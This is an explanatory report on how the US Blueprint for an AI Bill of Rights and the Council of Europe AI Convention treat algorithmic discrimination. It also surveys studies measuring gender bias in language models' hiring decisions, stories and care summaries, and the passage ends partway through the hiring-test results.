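# Algorithmic discrimination in the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and the Council of Europe AI convention, and what both mean for gender bias in language models

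## The two documents and the law behind them

Algorithmic discrimination occurs when an automated system helps put people at an unjustified disadvantage on grounds such as sex, race or age. Two documents address it. The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (the Blueprint) is a white paper that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published in 2022. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law that opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Both are relevant to language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because these models can treat or describe women and men differently.

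Both documents rely on older law, so a reader needs to know some discrimination law first. The Blueprint notes that civil rights laws already protect Americans against discrimination. The Explanatory Report, the official commentary on the Convention, makes a similar point (Council of Europe, 2024). It says the drafters did not intend to create new human rights, only to help states apply the existing ones to artificial intelligence. The report helps in reading the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it.

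### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected ground (a characteristic, such as sex, on which the law forbids discrimination). A shop owner discriminates directly if he turns a woman down for a job because he expects her to have children soon, even if he bears her no ill will.

Indirect discrimination starts with a rule that applies to everyone. Suppose a company refuses to interview anyone whose CV shows a break of more than a year. The rule does not mention sex, and it will exclude some men. But more women than men stop work to look after children, so it will exclude more women. That makes it unlawful unless the company can justify it adequately, for instance by showing that the job requires recent, unbroken experience.

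The US terms "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact" correspond closely, though not exactly, to direct and indirect discrimination. In the United States, someone who alleges disparate treatment generally has to prove that the employer intended to treat her differently. Under European Union law, the question is whether sex was the reason for the treatment, whatever the motive. The difference matters little when an interviewer makes a sexist remark, but it may matter more when software produces a score, because a court that requires intent then has to look for it in the people who built, bought or used the software.

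Software can discriminate directly or indirectly. A CV-screening program that scores the same CV lower when the name is Maria instead of Daniel appears to discriminate directly. A program that ignores names but marks down career breaks looks more like indirect discrimination, like the company's one-year rule. The career break is a proxy, a feature that correlates with a protected ground and can stand in for it.

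### How a language model picks up gendered patterns

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. It computes a probability for every possible next word (or fragment of a word), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. To make a chatbot, a developer trains the model further, partly on human judgements about which answers are better, until it follows instructions and answers questions.

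A language model can treat women and men differently without anyone writing a rule that tells it to. If "she" follows "the nurse" more often than "he" does in the training text, and "he" follows "the surgeon" more often than "she" does, a model that predicts the text well will have learned both patterns. These associations can then affect the reference letters, summaries of medical records or career advice it produces. Further training may weaken them, but it can also add new ones, because the people who judge the model's answers have associations of their own.

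Gender bias here means a systematic difference in how a model treats, judges or describes people according to gender. It may or may not be unlawful. For example, a chatbot that makes every nurse in its stories a woman shows gender bias, but it has not denied anyone a job because of their gender.

### The Blueprint and its authors

Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy in 1976 to advise the President and the President's staff on science and technology. The office has no power to regulate companies. In October 2021 it announced that it would develop "a bill of rights for an AI-powered world", and it spent the following year collecting views through panel discussions, public listening sessions, a formal request for information, and an email address open to anyone.

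At the launch a year later, the White House said that more than 30 federal agencies, departments and components had worked on the project and that hundreds of people had been consulted. The launch speech explained the motive mostly through those people's stories. In one, automated systems had removed women from the applicant pools for science and engineering jobs, and the women had no way to seek redress. The speaker then used hiring as a worked example, in which screening algorithms had favoured candidates who resembled a company's existing staff. In practice, this excluded women, Hispanic applicants and others from interviews. Such a company could look for the fault in its data, algorithm or hiring process, then collect better data or redesign the algorithm or process. The speech named no employer and gave no figures, so it is better evidence of the White House's concerns than of how common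 the problem was.

The other examples in the speech include rejected rental applications, mistaken arrests after face recognition and a biased algorithm for allocating organ transplants. Chatbots were not among the worries. The science office published the Blueprint less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The Blueprint contains five principles:

- **Safe and effective systems:** developers should test systems before deployment and monitor them afterwards.
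- **Algorithmic discrimination protections:** people should not face discrimination by algorithms, and those who design and use systems should do so equitably.
- **Data privacy:** people should have protection from abusive data practices and a say over how others use data about them.
- **Notice and explanation:** people should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributes to outcomes that affect them.
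- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback:** people should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put a problem right.

A longer technical companion follows, with practical steps for each principle.

The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights is a white paper, a report in which a government body sets out its thinking or proposals. It carries a disclaimer that it is non-binding and is not US government policy. Its title can mislead because the Bill of Rights in the US Constitution is law that courts enforce.

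### The Council of Europe is not the European Union

The Council of Europe is an international organisation in Strasbourg, founded in 1949, that now has 46 member states. It drew up the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty on civil and political rights, and includes the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the states concerned. The European Union is a separate and more tightly integrated body of 27 states, with its own parliament and court and the power to make laws that apply directly in its member states. One of those laws is the AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI systems in detail.

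The Council of Europe is easily confused with the EU, which has institutions called the European Council and the Council of the European Union. Every EU state also belongs to the Council of Europe, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022). So do the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine, which are outside the EU. The Council of Europe drafts treaties, and each state decides whether to join them. It cannot legislate for its members as the EU can.

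### How the Convention came about

Foreign ministers of the member states agreed in Helsinki in May 2019 that the fast development of AI made it necessary to explore a legal framework, according to the Council of Europe's *Artificial intelligence expert committee to explore the development of a legal framework* (2019). That September the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, set up an Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, known as CAHAI. From the start, the committee had to "take due account of a gender perspective", according to the terms of reference on the Council of Europe's *CAHAI* page. The United States took part as an observer.

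CAHAI's feasibility study, completed in December 2020, favoured a new binding treaty over another set of voluntary guidelines. More than 200 participants then joined a consultation, in which the binding option found broad support, according to Hoxtell (2025) in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. They disagreed about whether the treaty should regulate private companies directly and how strong its monitoring should be. CAHAI set out the possible elements of a treaty in December 2021 and handed over to its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), which negotiated the treaty.

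The 46 member states had voting rights in the CAI. The Explanatory Report lists eleven non-member states that took part in the negotiations as observers: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission represented the EU, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry also had observer status.

Hoxtell, drawing on interviews, found that the Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission mainly wanted to keep the treaty from conflicting with the AI Act, which the EU was still writing. Its officials deliberately slowed the negotiations until the EU states gave them a formal mandate in November 2022, and serious bargaining began only in the spring of 2023. Congress had not settled on any general approach to AI, and US officials did not want a treaty to get ahead of domestic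 law. They pressed for high-level principles and for a text limited to the public sector's use of AI.

Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed the United States in asking for flexibility, particularly over private companies. The European side could compromise because the AI Act would bind companies in the EU anyway, and many EU governments cared more about how many countries joined than about how strict the text was. Civil society groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch warned that a treaty without enforceable rights might become a mere declaration of principles. The compromise left each state some choice in how it deals with private companies, which build most language models.

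The Biden administration produced the Blueprint and also played a leading role in the treaty talks, although its science office had said that the Blueprint would not determine the US position in any international negotiation. When the United States signed the Convention, the State Department (2024) welcomed it as a shared baseline for AI activities "by governments", which fits the narrower treaty that US negotiators had wanted.

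The Committee of Ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* page, it had ten signatories when it opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, shows that Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, Switzerland in March 2025 and Albania in June 2026.

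The Convention has 36 articles in eight chapters.

| Chapter | Articles | Matter |
|---|---|---|
| I. General provisions | 1–3 | Purpose, definition of an AI system, scope |
| II. General obligations | 4–5 | Human rights, democratic processes, the rule of law |
| III. Principles | 6–13 | Dignity, transparency, accountability, equality and non-discrimination (Article 10), privacy, reliability, safe innovation |
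| IV. Remedies | 14–15 | Remedies, complaints and procedural safeguards |
| V. Risks and adverse impacts | 16 | Assessing and reducing risks, including testing |
| VI. Implementation | 17–22 | Non-discrimination in carrying out the treaty, disability and children's rights, public consultation, digital skills |
| VII. Follow-up and co-operation | 23–26 | Conference of the Parties, reporting, national oversight bodies |
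| VIII. Final clauses | 27–36 | Signature, entry into force, reservations, withdrawal |

### From signature to Party

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out general principles and leaves much of the detail to national law and later agreements. The preamble refers to the Convention's "framework character" and says that further instruments may supplement it on specific issues (Council of Europe, 2024). The Convention places obligations on states and the EU. These obligations affect a company that sells a chatbot only through the laws or other measures that governments use to carry them out.

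A state that signs the Convention becomes a signatory. Signing expresses support for the text and opens the way to joining, but does not yet oblige the state to carry out the treaty's terms. The state takes on that obligation by ratifying, which means completing its own approval procedure and then depositing a formal document with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. (The Convention also allows "acceptance" or "approval", which have the same effect.) A signatory that has ratified is a Party and is bound by the treaty once it is in force.

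The EU signed the convention in September 2024 but did not ratify it until 15 May 2026, twenty months later. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) started the approval procedure nine months after signing. The European Parliament gave its consent in March 2026, and the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) completed the internal procedure in April. Under that decision, only the EU is to become a Party, not France, Germany or any other member state separately.

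Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, before the Convention can enter into force. The Convention then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. If the ratification that met both conditions arrived on 10 January, the treaty would enter into force on 1 May.

The Blueprint was never binding, and it is now on an archived White House website with a notice that the material is "frozen in time". The Treaty Database lists 21 signatories to the Convention but only one ratification, the EU's, and the Convention is not yet in force.

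## What counts as discrimination in each document

The Blueprint defines discrimination by automated systems. The Convention does not define it and relies on the equality law that already binds each state. The two documents can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether the same language model discriminates.

### The Blueprint's definition

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy uses the term algorithmic discrimination for cases where an automated system contributes to "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" based on race, sex, religion, age, disability or another listed characteristic. The office added that it did not mean discrimination in the technical sense of telling items apart, as a spam filter does when it separates junk from ordinary mail.

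"Contribute to" means the system need not make the decision itself. If a model ranks 200 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 20 CVs, the ranking contributed to the rejection of the other 180, even though the recruiter chose whom to interview. A language model that only summarises CVs could also contribute, if it leaves out achievements for women that it includes for men. The definition sets no minimum contribution, so read literally, it covers a summary that tipped one close decision as well as a score that settled hundreds.

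The Blueprint's definition of discrimination depends on the word "unjustified", which it does not define. A fire service may need recruits who can carry a heavy load up a ladder, and a program that scores strength will reject more women than men. Most people would accept that if the test matches the job. It is harder to say whether a bank may keep a lending model that is slightly more accurate than the alternatives but turns down more women. Under the Blueprint's technical companion, whoever runs a system should document each such disparity and a justification for continuing to use the system, but the companion gives no standard for judging that justification. Under US employment law, by contrast, an employer generally has to show that a practice with a disparate impact is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.

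"Different treatment or impacts" covers both direct and indirect discrimination, so it includes both the program that scores Maria's CV below Daniel's and the one that marks down career breaks. The rest of the Blueprint supports this broad reading, although the definition's phrase "based on" sex could be read to exclude neutral rules. The office warned about proxies and asked organisations to look for them by testing which features in their data correlate with demographic information. In one of its examples, advertising systems designed to predict who was most likely to click on a job advert showed adverts for supermarket cashiers overwhelmingly to women.

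The Blueprint's definition does not mention intent, which disparate treatment claims in the United States generally require. Disparate impact claims do not require intent, but not every civil rights law allows them, and the federal government has since retreated from enforcing them.

"Disfavoring" requires a disadvantage. A chatbot that suggests different birthday presents for men and women treats them differently, but doesn't obviously disadvantage either group. Advising women to ask for a lower starting salary than equally qualified men clearly does disadvantage women.

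The Blueprint lists many grounds of discrimination, including sex, which covers pregnancy, childbirth and related medical conditions, gender identity, intersex status and sexual orientation. The US Supreme Court had already held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that an employer who fires someone for being gay or transgender discriminates because of sex. The Blueprint's examples include airport body scanners, which an operator sets to "male" or "female" after looking at the traveller. The scanners flag transgender travellers for extra screening more often than others.

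The list ends with any other classification that the law protects, so it can grow only as the law does, which leaves a gap. If a model marks down part-time work, a woman can object that the rule harms women as a group, but a man with the same part-time record may have no protected ground to rely on. A Council of Europe study quoted by Statewatch (2019) warned that AI makes possible new kinds of unfair differentiation that laws limited to protected characteristics do not cover.

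### Equity, and conduct that the law may not forbid

The science office wrote that algorithmic discrimination "may violate legal protections", depending on the circumstances, not that it always does. It also recommended steps beyond existing law to help underserved communities, even where no specific legal protection clearly applies. It acknowledged that some of the protections would need new laws.

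These further steps are based on equity, which the Blueprint defines as "consistent and systematic fair, just, and impartial treatment of all individuals". The definition says that fair treatment must take account of whether people belong to communities that have been denied it. Its examples of such communities include women, girls and non-binary people, several racial and religious minorities, older people, people with disabilities, people in rural areas and people affected by persistent poverty.

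Equity therefore covers more groups than the list of protected grounds does. US civil rights law does not generally protect people from discrimination for living in rural areas or being poor, but a company that followed the Blueprint would consider both groups when designing a system. The office also wanted organisations to assess harm to communities as well as to individuals. It noted that harm that shows up most clearly across a whole community has sometimes been difficult to address under existing law. A chatbot's small, repeated slights might be an example, since the harm to any single user may be minor.

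Under the technical companion, an organisation should mitigate a disparity that could lead to algorithmic discrimination, cause meaningful harm or "violate equity goals". A company could therefore have reason to change a system even if its lawyers were confident of winning in court.

### Article 10 of the Convention

Article 10(1) requires each Party to adopt or maintain measures "with a view to ensuring" that AI activities "respect equality, including gender equality, and the prohibition of discrimination". The words "with a view to ensuring" make this a duty to work towards a result, not a guarantee that no system will discriminate. The article refers to "applicable international and domestic law" for what equality, gender equality and discrimination mean, and does not define them itself.

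The drafters explained in the Explanatory Report that they meant the existing body of human rights law. They listed many sources, including:

- the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty
- CEDAW, the United Nations treaty on discrimination against women
- Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and its Protocol No. 12
- the EU's equality directives, including those on equal treatment of women and men at work and in access to goods and services
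- national constitutions, statutes and court decisions.

The word "applicable" limits each state's obligations to the law that binds it. The United States, for example, signed CEDAW but never ratified it. Article 14 of the European Convention forbids discrimination only in connection with the other rights in that treaty. Protocol No. 12 extends the ban to any right set out in law, but some member states have not ratified it.

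The grounds of discrimination vary too. In their comments on another article, the drafters noted that human rights treaties usually contain open-ended lists of grounds, which courts and expert bodies interpret, and that systems may differ. The Explanatory Report states that references to domestic law count only where it protects human rights better than the applicable international law does, so states cannot use weak domestic laws to offer less protection.

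Because Article 10 relies on existing law, dozens of countries with different legal traditions did not have to agree on a new definition of discrimination, and the treaty's meaning can develop as courts decide new cases. But nobody can tell from Article 10 alone whether a particular use of a language model is discriminatory, and the article does not fill gaps in existing law when the discrimination comes from software.

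### The dispute over "sex" and "gender"

Governments do not all read "gender equality" in the same way, as an argument about a related document shows. In 2025 the EU had to decide what position to take on the Council of Europe's draft of *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2026), a non-binding recommendation on equality and AI. Bulgaria abstained from the vote, and its statement appears in a note on the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025).

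Bulgaria affirmed its commitment to equality and accepted the need to examine the risks of AI, but it objected to the recommendation's terminology. In 2018 its Constitutional Court had found that the Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on violence against women, promotes concepts of gender that are incompatible with the Bulgarian constitution. In 2021 the court added that "sex" in the constitution has only a biological meaning. Bulgaria therefore could not accept a distinction between sex as a biological category and gender as a social construct, and said it would read the recommendation's gender terms as references to biological sex.

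Hungary opposed the decision, partly because it disputed the EU's legal basis for acting. It also told the Council of the European Union that it interprets "gender" as "sex" and gender equality as equal chances and opportunities for women and men. The recommendation that the Committee of Ministers adopted in March 2026 lists sex and gender separately, and also lists gender identity and expression.

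These statements are about the recommendation and do not settle the meaning of the Convention. The dispute does not affect most comparisons between women and men. If a program scores Maria's CV below Daniel's identical one, Bulgaria's reading protects her as much as any other. The dispute matters more for a transgender woman whom a screening model rejects because her current name does not match the name on her old certificates. The Blueprint covers her expressly, because its definition of sex includes gender identity. Under Article 10 of the Convention, her protection depends on which human rights treaties and national laws apply, and on how courts interpret them.

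### Whether the second paragraph of Article 10 adds anything

The second paragraph of Article 10 also commits each Party to measures against inequality, with the aim of "fair, just and equitable outcomes". This appears to go further than the first paragraph, because it covers inequalities that can remain after discrimination stops. For example, a state could stop all discrimination by hiring software and still have few women in engineering jobs because few women apply.

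The Explanatory Report partly supports this reading. It says states should do more than require that nobody be treated less favourably "without objective and reasonable justification". They should also have measures to overcome structural and historical inequalities, informed where appropriate by the views of the people affected.

Because legal systems differ, the drafters let each Party meet the obligation by applying its existing legal frameworks to AI. This fits their general position that the treaty creates no new human rights obligations. In the draft that the Council of Europe published in December 2023, states undertook "to adopt measures" against inequality. The final version changed this to "adopt or maintain", which allows a government to rely on measures it already has.

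The second paragraph still sets some requirements. The negotiators added that the measures must relate to activities in the lifecycle of AI systems, so an existing equality law can count if it applies to AI, but a general campaign for equal pay that has no bearing on AI probably cannot. A state whose courts punished every act of discrimination but which did nothing to overcome inequality would not meet these requirements. On the most plausible reading, a Party must be able to point to some such measure, but its government largely decides what the measure contains and how ambitious it is. A woman could not use the paragraph by itself to demand a particular change to a particular AI system.

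The second paragraph of Article 10 resembles the Blueprint's idea of equity, because both go beyond a ban on discrimination. But the Blueprint defines equity as a way of treating people, while the treaty refers to outcomes. The Blueprint also names specific communities, which Article 10 does not, although the treaty's preamble mentions inequalities experienced by women and by people in vulnerable situations. Most importantly, organisations that build and use systems can act on the Blueprint's advice directly, while Article 10 affects them only through government action.

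### Bias, inequality and discrimination

Gender bias is a pattern in how a model behaves, while inequality is a fact about society, such as a shortage of women among surgeons. Calling something discrimination means judging that a person or organisation has wrongly put people at a disadvantage because of a protected ground, or through a rule that it cannot justify. In teaching slides on EU gender equality law, Luetz quotes the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, who similarly says that discriminating in the generic sense only means differentiating, which is not wrongful, but that many instances of differentiating between people by social group are wrongful.

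Inequality, gender bias and discrimination can each occur without the others. A chatbot that correctly answers that most nurses are women describes an inequality without showing bias. A chatbot that gives female characters longer descriptions than male ones shows gender bias, but it probably hasn't discriminated against anyone. Discrimination can also come from an accurate model. Suppose women at a company do take more parental leave than men, and a model predicts leave correctly and marks female applicants down for it. An employer who uses the model this way discriminates against women.

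The drafters of the Convention kept bias and discrimination apart. They wrote in the Explanatory Report of bias that "can constitute unlawful discrimination", which leaves room for bias that does not. They described several ways in which it enters a system:

- Developers may have stereotypes of their own, conscious or not.
- The model on which a company builds its system may already be biased.
- The training data may be inaccurate or unrepresentative (the text has "accurate", apparently a slip), or developers may combine or evaluate data badly.
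- A system may pick up bias once it is in use, through a biased environment, misuse or a deliberate attack.
- People may trust the output too much, or notice only the results that support their own views.

The second point is especially relevant to language models, because many companies build products on a model that another company trained. A firm that sells a CV-screening tool may inherit stereotypes from that model even if its own code and data contain none. The last point concerns users, such as a recruiter who would question a colleague's negative assessment of a candidate but may accept the same assessment from a program.

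The drafters also distinguished between technical bias, which machine learning adds to what is already in the data, and social bias, which comes from a failure to account for past or present inequalities. Suppose that 80 per cent of the nurses in a model's training text are women. If the model always picks the most probable next word, it may write "she" for the nurse in every story. The increase from 80 to 100 per cent comes from the way the model picks words, so it is technical bias. Most chatbots pick words with some randomness, which weakens this effect. The original 80 per cent may reflect who works as a nurse. If a developer uses that figure to decide who should see adverts for nursing courses, without considering why so few men are nurses, the result is social bias.

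### A hiring tool that penalised the word "women's"

The clearest example of gender discrimination in the Blueprint is a hiring tool that had learned the features of a company's employees, most of whom were men. It penalised CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and rejected female applicants for spurious reasons. The tool appears to be Amazon's recruiting system. ITPro's *Council of Europe urges a "precautionary" approach to algorithmic systems* reports that Amazon scrapped the system after finding it biased against women.

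A tool can learn this without anyone mentioning sex. If it rewards CVs that resemble those of existing employees, and hardly any of those employees belonged to a women's club or team, the word "women's" marks a CV as different and the tool lowers its score. Yet captaining a women's chess club is as good a sign of leadership as captaining any other chess club.

This meets the Blueprint's definition because the ranking contributed to rejections, the word had nothing to do with the job, and the people who lost out were women. It is less clear whether the discrimination was direct or indirect. The word is not the same as sex, since a man who had coached a women's football team would also have lost points, but it is much more closely tied to sex than a career break is.

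Discrimination through a proxy can be direct or indirect, according to the Council of Europe's *Begründung zur Empfehlung CM/Rec(2026)1 des Ministerkomitees an die Mitgliedstaaten* (2026), the German version of the commentary on the recommendation. The law mostly treats it as indirect. The commentary also notes that CAHAI, the committee that did the preparatory work for the Convention, warned in 2020 that the growing importance of proxies in machine learning might put the traditional distinction in doubt. The distinction makes no difference under the Blueprint, because its definition covers both forms. It could matter a great deal in a US court, since nobody at the company seems to have intended to exclude women.

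Article 10 leads to the same conclusion indirectly, through the discrimination law that applies in each Party. In an EU country, that law includes the directive on equal treatment of women and men at work, and a rejected applicant would rely on the national law implementing it.

### A story generator that makes every nurse a woman

A story generator that always makes the nurse a woman may cause harm even though it decides nothing about a real person. The harm would be representational, meaning that it comes from how a group is described or left out. Male nurses never appear in the stories, and readers may come to see nursing as women's work.

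It is doubtful whether this counts as algorithmic discrimination under the Blueprint. Characters in a story are not people whom the system can disfavour, so the argument has to rest on the effect on readers. The science office's examples offer some support, because they include search engines that returned mostly sexualised results for "Black girls", "Asian girls" and "Latina girls". Those searches involved no decision about a particular girl, so the office evidently thought that the way a system portrays a group can be discriminatory. But the results were degrading, unlike a story about a female nurse. The Blueprint also applies only to systems that could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to important services, so a bedtime-story app probably falls outside it. A school careers program that used the same stories to introduce children to different jobs would be a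 stronger case.

The Convention may reach further here, because Article 10 refers to gender equality as well as discrimination. CEDAW, one of the treaties on the drafters' list, requires states to act against prejudices and practices based on stereotyped roles for men and women. A Party also bound by CEDAW could therefore treat stereotypes in AI-generated stories as falling under Article 10. It might pay for research on stereotypes or set standards for the software its schools buy. It would not have to ban the stories, and a ban could conflict with freedom of expression. None of this would give a male nurse a claim against the developer.

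### Systems that favour women

Some language models have favoured female candidates in tests. If an employer used such a model to screen applicants, equally qualified men would lose interviews because of their sex. The Blueprint's definition of algorithmic discrimination covers these men because it protects people on the basis of sex, without limiting that protection to women. Its definition of equity lists women and girls, but not men as a group, among underserved communities. But that definition still requires impartial treatment of all individuals, and the disparity tests the Blueprint recommends would check for disadvantage to either sex.

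The law behind Article 10 also protects men from sex discrimination. An employer could hardly defend the model under the article's second paragraph, which covers measures that a state adopts or maintains to overcome inequalities. An accidental preference in a commercial model is not such a measure.

A deliberate correction is more difficult. Suppose a company finds that its screening model gives women an average score of 62 and men 67, although the two groups do equally well in the job. It adds five points to every woman's score, which makes the averages equal but is a crude correction. If the model had been penalising CVs that contain the word "women's", a woman whose CV never contained it gets five points she did not need, while a woman who lost 15 points because of it is still ten short. Some men will lose interviews to women whom the model had already scored correctly.

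The Blueprint allows for such a correction. It warns against using demographic information directly in a system, but makes an exception for "using a system to counter discrimination". That exception does not change the law, and the Blueprint's disclaimer says that following its principles may not satisfy existing statutes. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests on the basis of sex. Whether a model's score for a CV counts as such a test is debatable, but the company would be taking a risk. It would be safer to follow the technical companion's other suggestions and change the input data, or compare several models and choose the one with the least adverse impact. The company could stop the model from penalising the word "women's", which would help the women who had lost points without giving anyone a bonus for her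 sex.

The second paragraph of Article 10 leaves more room for corrections, since its aim is equitable outcomes. The Council of Europe recommendation also mentions positive action, measures that help a disadvantaged group to take part fully. But states can act under Article 10 only as far as their other human rights obligations allow, and EU law limits preferences for women. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically gave women priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule because employers had to consider each candidate individually and could choose the man for specific reasons. A program that adds five points to every woman's score, without anyone reviewing the individual applications, is closer to the rule that the court rejected.

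## Gender bias in language models: what has been measured

Researchers have tested language models for gender bias in stories, hiring decisions, care records and career advice. The bias they measured varies in size and direction. In recent hiring tests, most models slightly favoured women, but some of the same models advised men to ask for higher salaries than equally qualified women.

The table sorts the biases in these studies into four kinds, according to what the model produces.

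| Kind of gender bias | Example | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped content | Every nurse in a chatbot's stories is a woman | Mainly representational |
| Unequal decisions about people | A screening program accepts Daniel and rejects Maria on the same CV | Allocative |
| Unequal descriptions in records | A summary of care notes names a man's illness but not a woman's | Representational, and allocative if it affects her care |
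| Unequal answers to users | A chatbot tells a woman to ask for less pay than a man | Representational, and allocative if she follows the advice |

Allocative harm occurs when people receive an unequal share of something valuable, such as jobs, care or credit. Representational harm comes from how people are portrayed, as with the story generator that makes every nurse a woman, and it can occur without a decision about any particular person. One output can cause both. A summary that plays down an old woman's illness misdescribes her, and she may also receive fewer hours of home care if a social worker relies on it.

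### The name-swap test

Most of the studies use a name-swap test, in which the researcher runs the same input twice, changing only the gender markers. The method comes from labour economics. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with White-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

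A large recent example for language models is Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, who proceeded roughly as follows:

1. They collected about 6,000 real adverts for entry-level jobs in the United States.
2. For each advert they invented pairs of candidates with the same education, work history and age. One had a man's name and the other a woman's.
3. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. The model saw one candidate at a time. They also turned off the randomness in the model's choice of words, so that chance would not produce a difference.
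4. They counted the pairs in which the two candidates got different answers.
5. They checked whether the split in those pairs was too uneven to be chance.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, gave an interview to only the man in 1,750 of 48,048 pairs and to only the woman in 827. The difference of 923 pairs means that the model favoured men by 1.92 percentage points. In all the other pairs both candidates got the same answer, so those pairs showed no gender difference.

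If gender made no difference, the 2,577 split pairs should divide about evenly. McNemar's test, the standard check for paired data, computes (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*), where *b* and *c* are the numbers of pairs that split in each direction. The result here is about 330, and anything above 3.84 is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so chance is not a realistic explanation for the uneven split.

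Swapping gender in prose takes more work than changing a name on a form. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) started with the records of 3,046 older people in one London borough. He used Meta's Llama 3 to rewrite each note for the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". He discarded any pair in which corresponding sentences differed in word count, not counting words such as "man" and "woman". After this and several other exclusions, 617 pairs remained.

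Prose output is also harder to compare. Rickman counted words and used software that rates how positive or negative a sentence is. He first tested three such programs on the original pairs, which differed only in gender, and dropped one that gave the male and female versions significantly different scores.

### What a name swap misses

A name-swap test can't detect indirect discrimination. If a model marks down career breaks, Maria's CV and Daniel's identical one lose the same number of points, so the test shows no gap. The model will still reject more women, because women take more career breaks. To detect this, an employer needs a disparity test, which compares results for the women and men who actually applied.

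Wording can signal gender, as names can. Dunham (2026) reports in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* that research at Johns Hopkins University found chatbots gave less formal and less complex replies to wording associated with women. A test that changed only the name would have missed this difference.

A model may also favour a particular name for reasons unrelated to gender. In *Fragile preferences*, a study of how the order of options affects models' choices, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku chose "Christopher Taylor" over "Andrew Harris", another man, in 82 of 128 trials. A researcher who compared one man's name with one woman's could mistake such a preference for gender bias, so careful studies use many names. The order in which candidates appeared generally mattered more than their gender, which is a reason to test each candidate alone or to run every comparison in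 both orders.

Swapping the gender in a text does not always give a fair comparison. Rickman left out records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific body parts, such as a history of mastectomy, because changing the pronouns would have changed the situation described. His results therefore do not cover these records, although a poor summary of one could do serious harm. When a user asks for a story about a nurse, the request has no name to change, so researchers have to count how often the nurse is a woman and choose what to compare that count with.

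### Stereotyped content

Early studies found overt stereotypes. According to *Reinforcing intensive motherhood*, a 2024 UNESCO report found that language models linked women with home, family, children and marriage, and men with business, income and careers.

Developers have probably worked on the best-known cases, such as nurses and doctors, since then. Partly for that reason, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, tested stories about talking animals, which they expected developers to have overlooked. They gave six models the start of a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, and had them continue it. They varied the animal, the destination and the degree of randomness, collected 23,800 stories, and recorded which pronouns the models used for the animal.

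The animal was male in 40.6 per cent of the stories and female in 2.2 per cent. In the rest the model wrote "it" or repeated the animal's name. Dogs were female in 19 of 3,400 stories and bears in 8. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had the highest share of male characters, at 65.2 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of female ones, at 3.8 per cent.

In an earlier survey, people who completed a nearly identical story made the animal female 13.4 per cent of the time. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female character. That somewhat overstates the gap, because the people saw only a version in which the animal goes to a river. In the models' river stories, 2.8 per cent of the animals were female, about a fifth of the human figure. The models also wrote fewer male animals than people did in that setting, 31.6 per cent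 against 39.8, because they used neutral wording more often. When a model did give the animal a gender, it chose male about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for people.

The 1,327 people were volunteers, mostly readers of an online magazine, so they may not be typical. The stories were all in English and no more than three sentences long. Even so, the result shows the risk of relying on neutral wording to remedy bias. A developer who measured only how often these models avoid "he" would think they had improved on human writers, even though female characters had almost disappeared.

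Stereotyped content can also feed into decisions. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) found that online media show women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. The researchers then had ChatGPT write about 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations, using male and female names. According to a press summary by Nature Asia, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. When asked to assess the CVs, ChatGPT rated older men above the women. A recruiter who used the same model to judge real applicants might get the same preference for older men.

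### Unequal decisions about people

Gao and colleagues ran their hiring test on 13 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Only GPT-3.5 significantly favoured men. Ten models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points. The other two, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, showed no significant gap.

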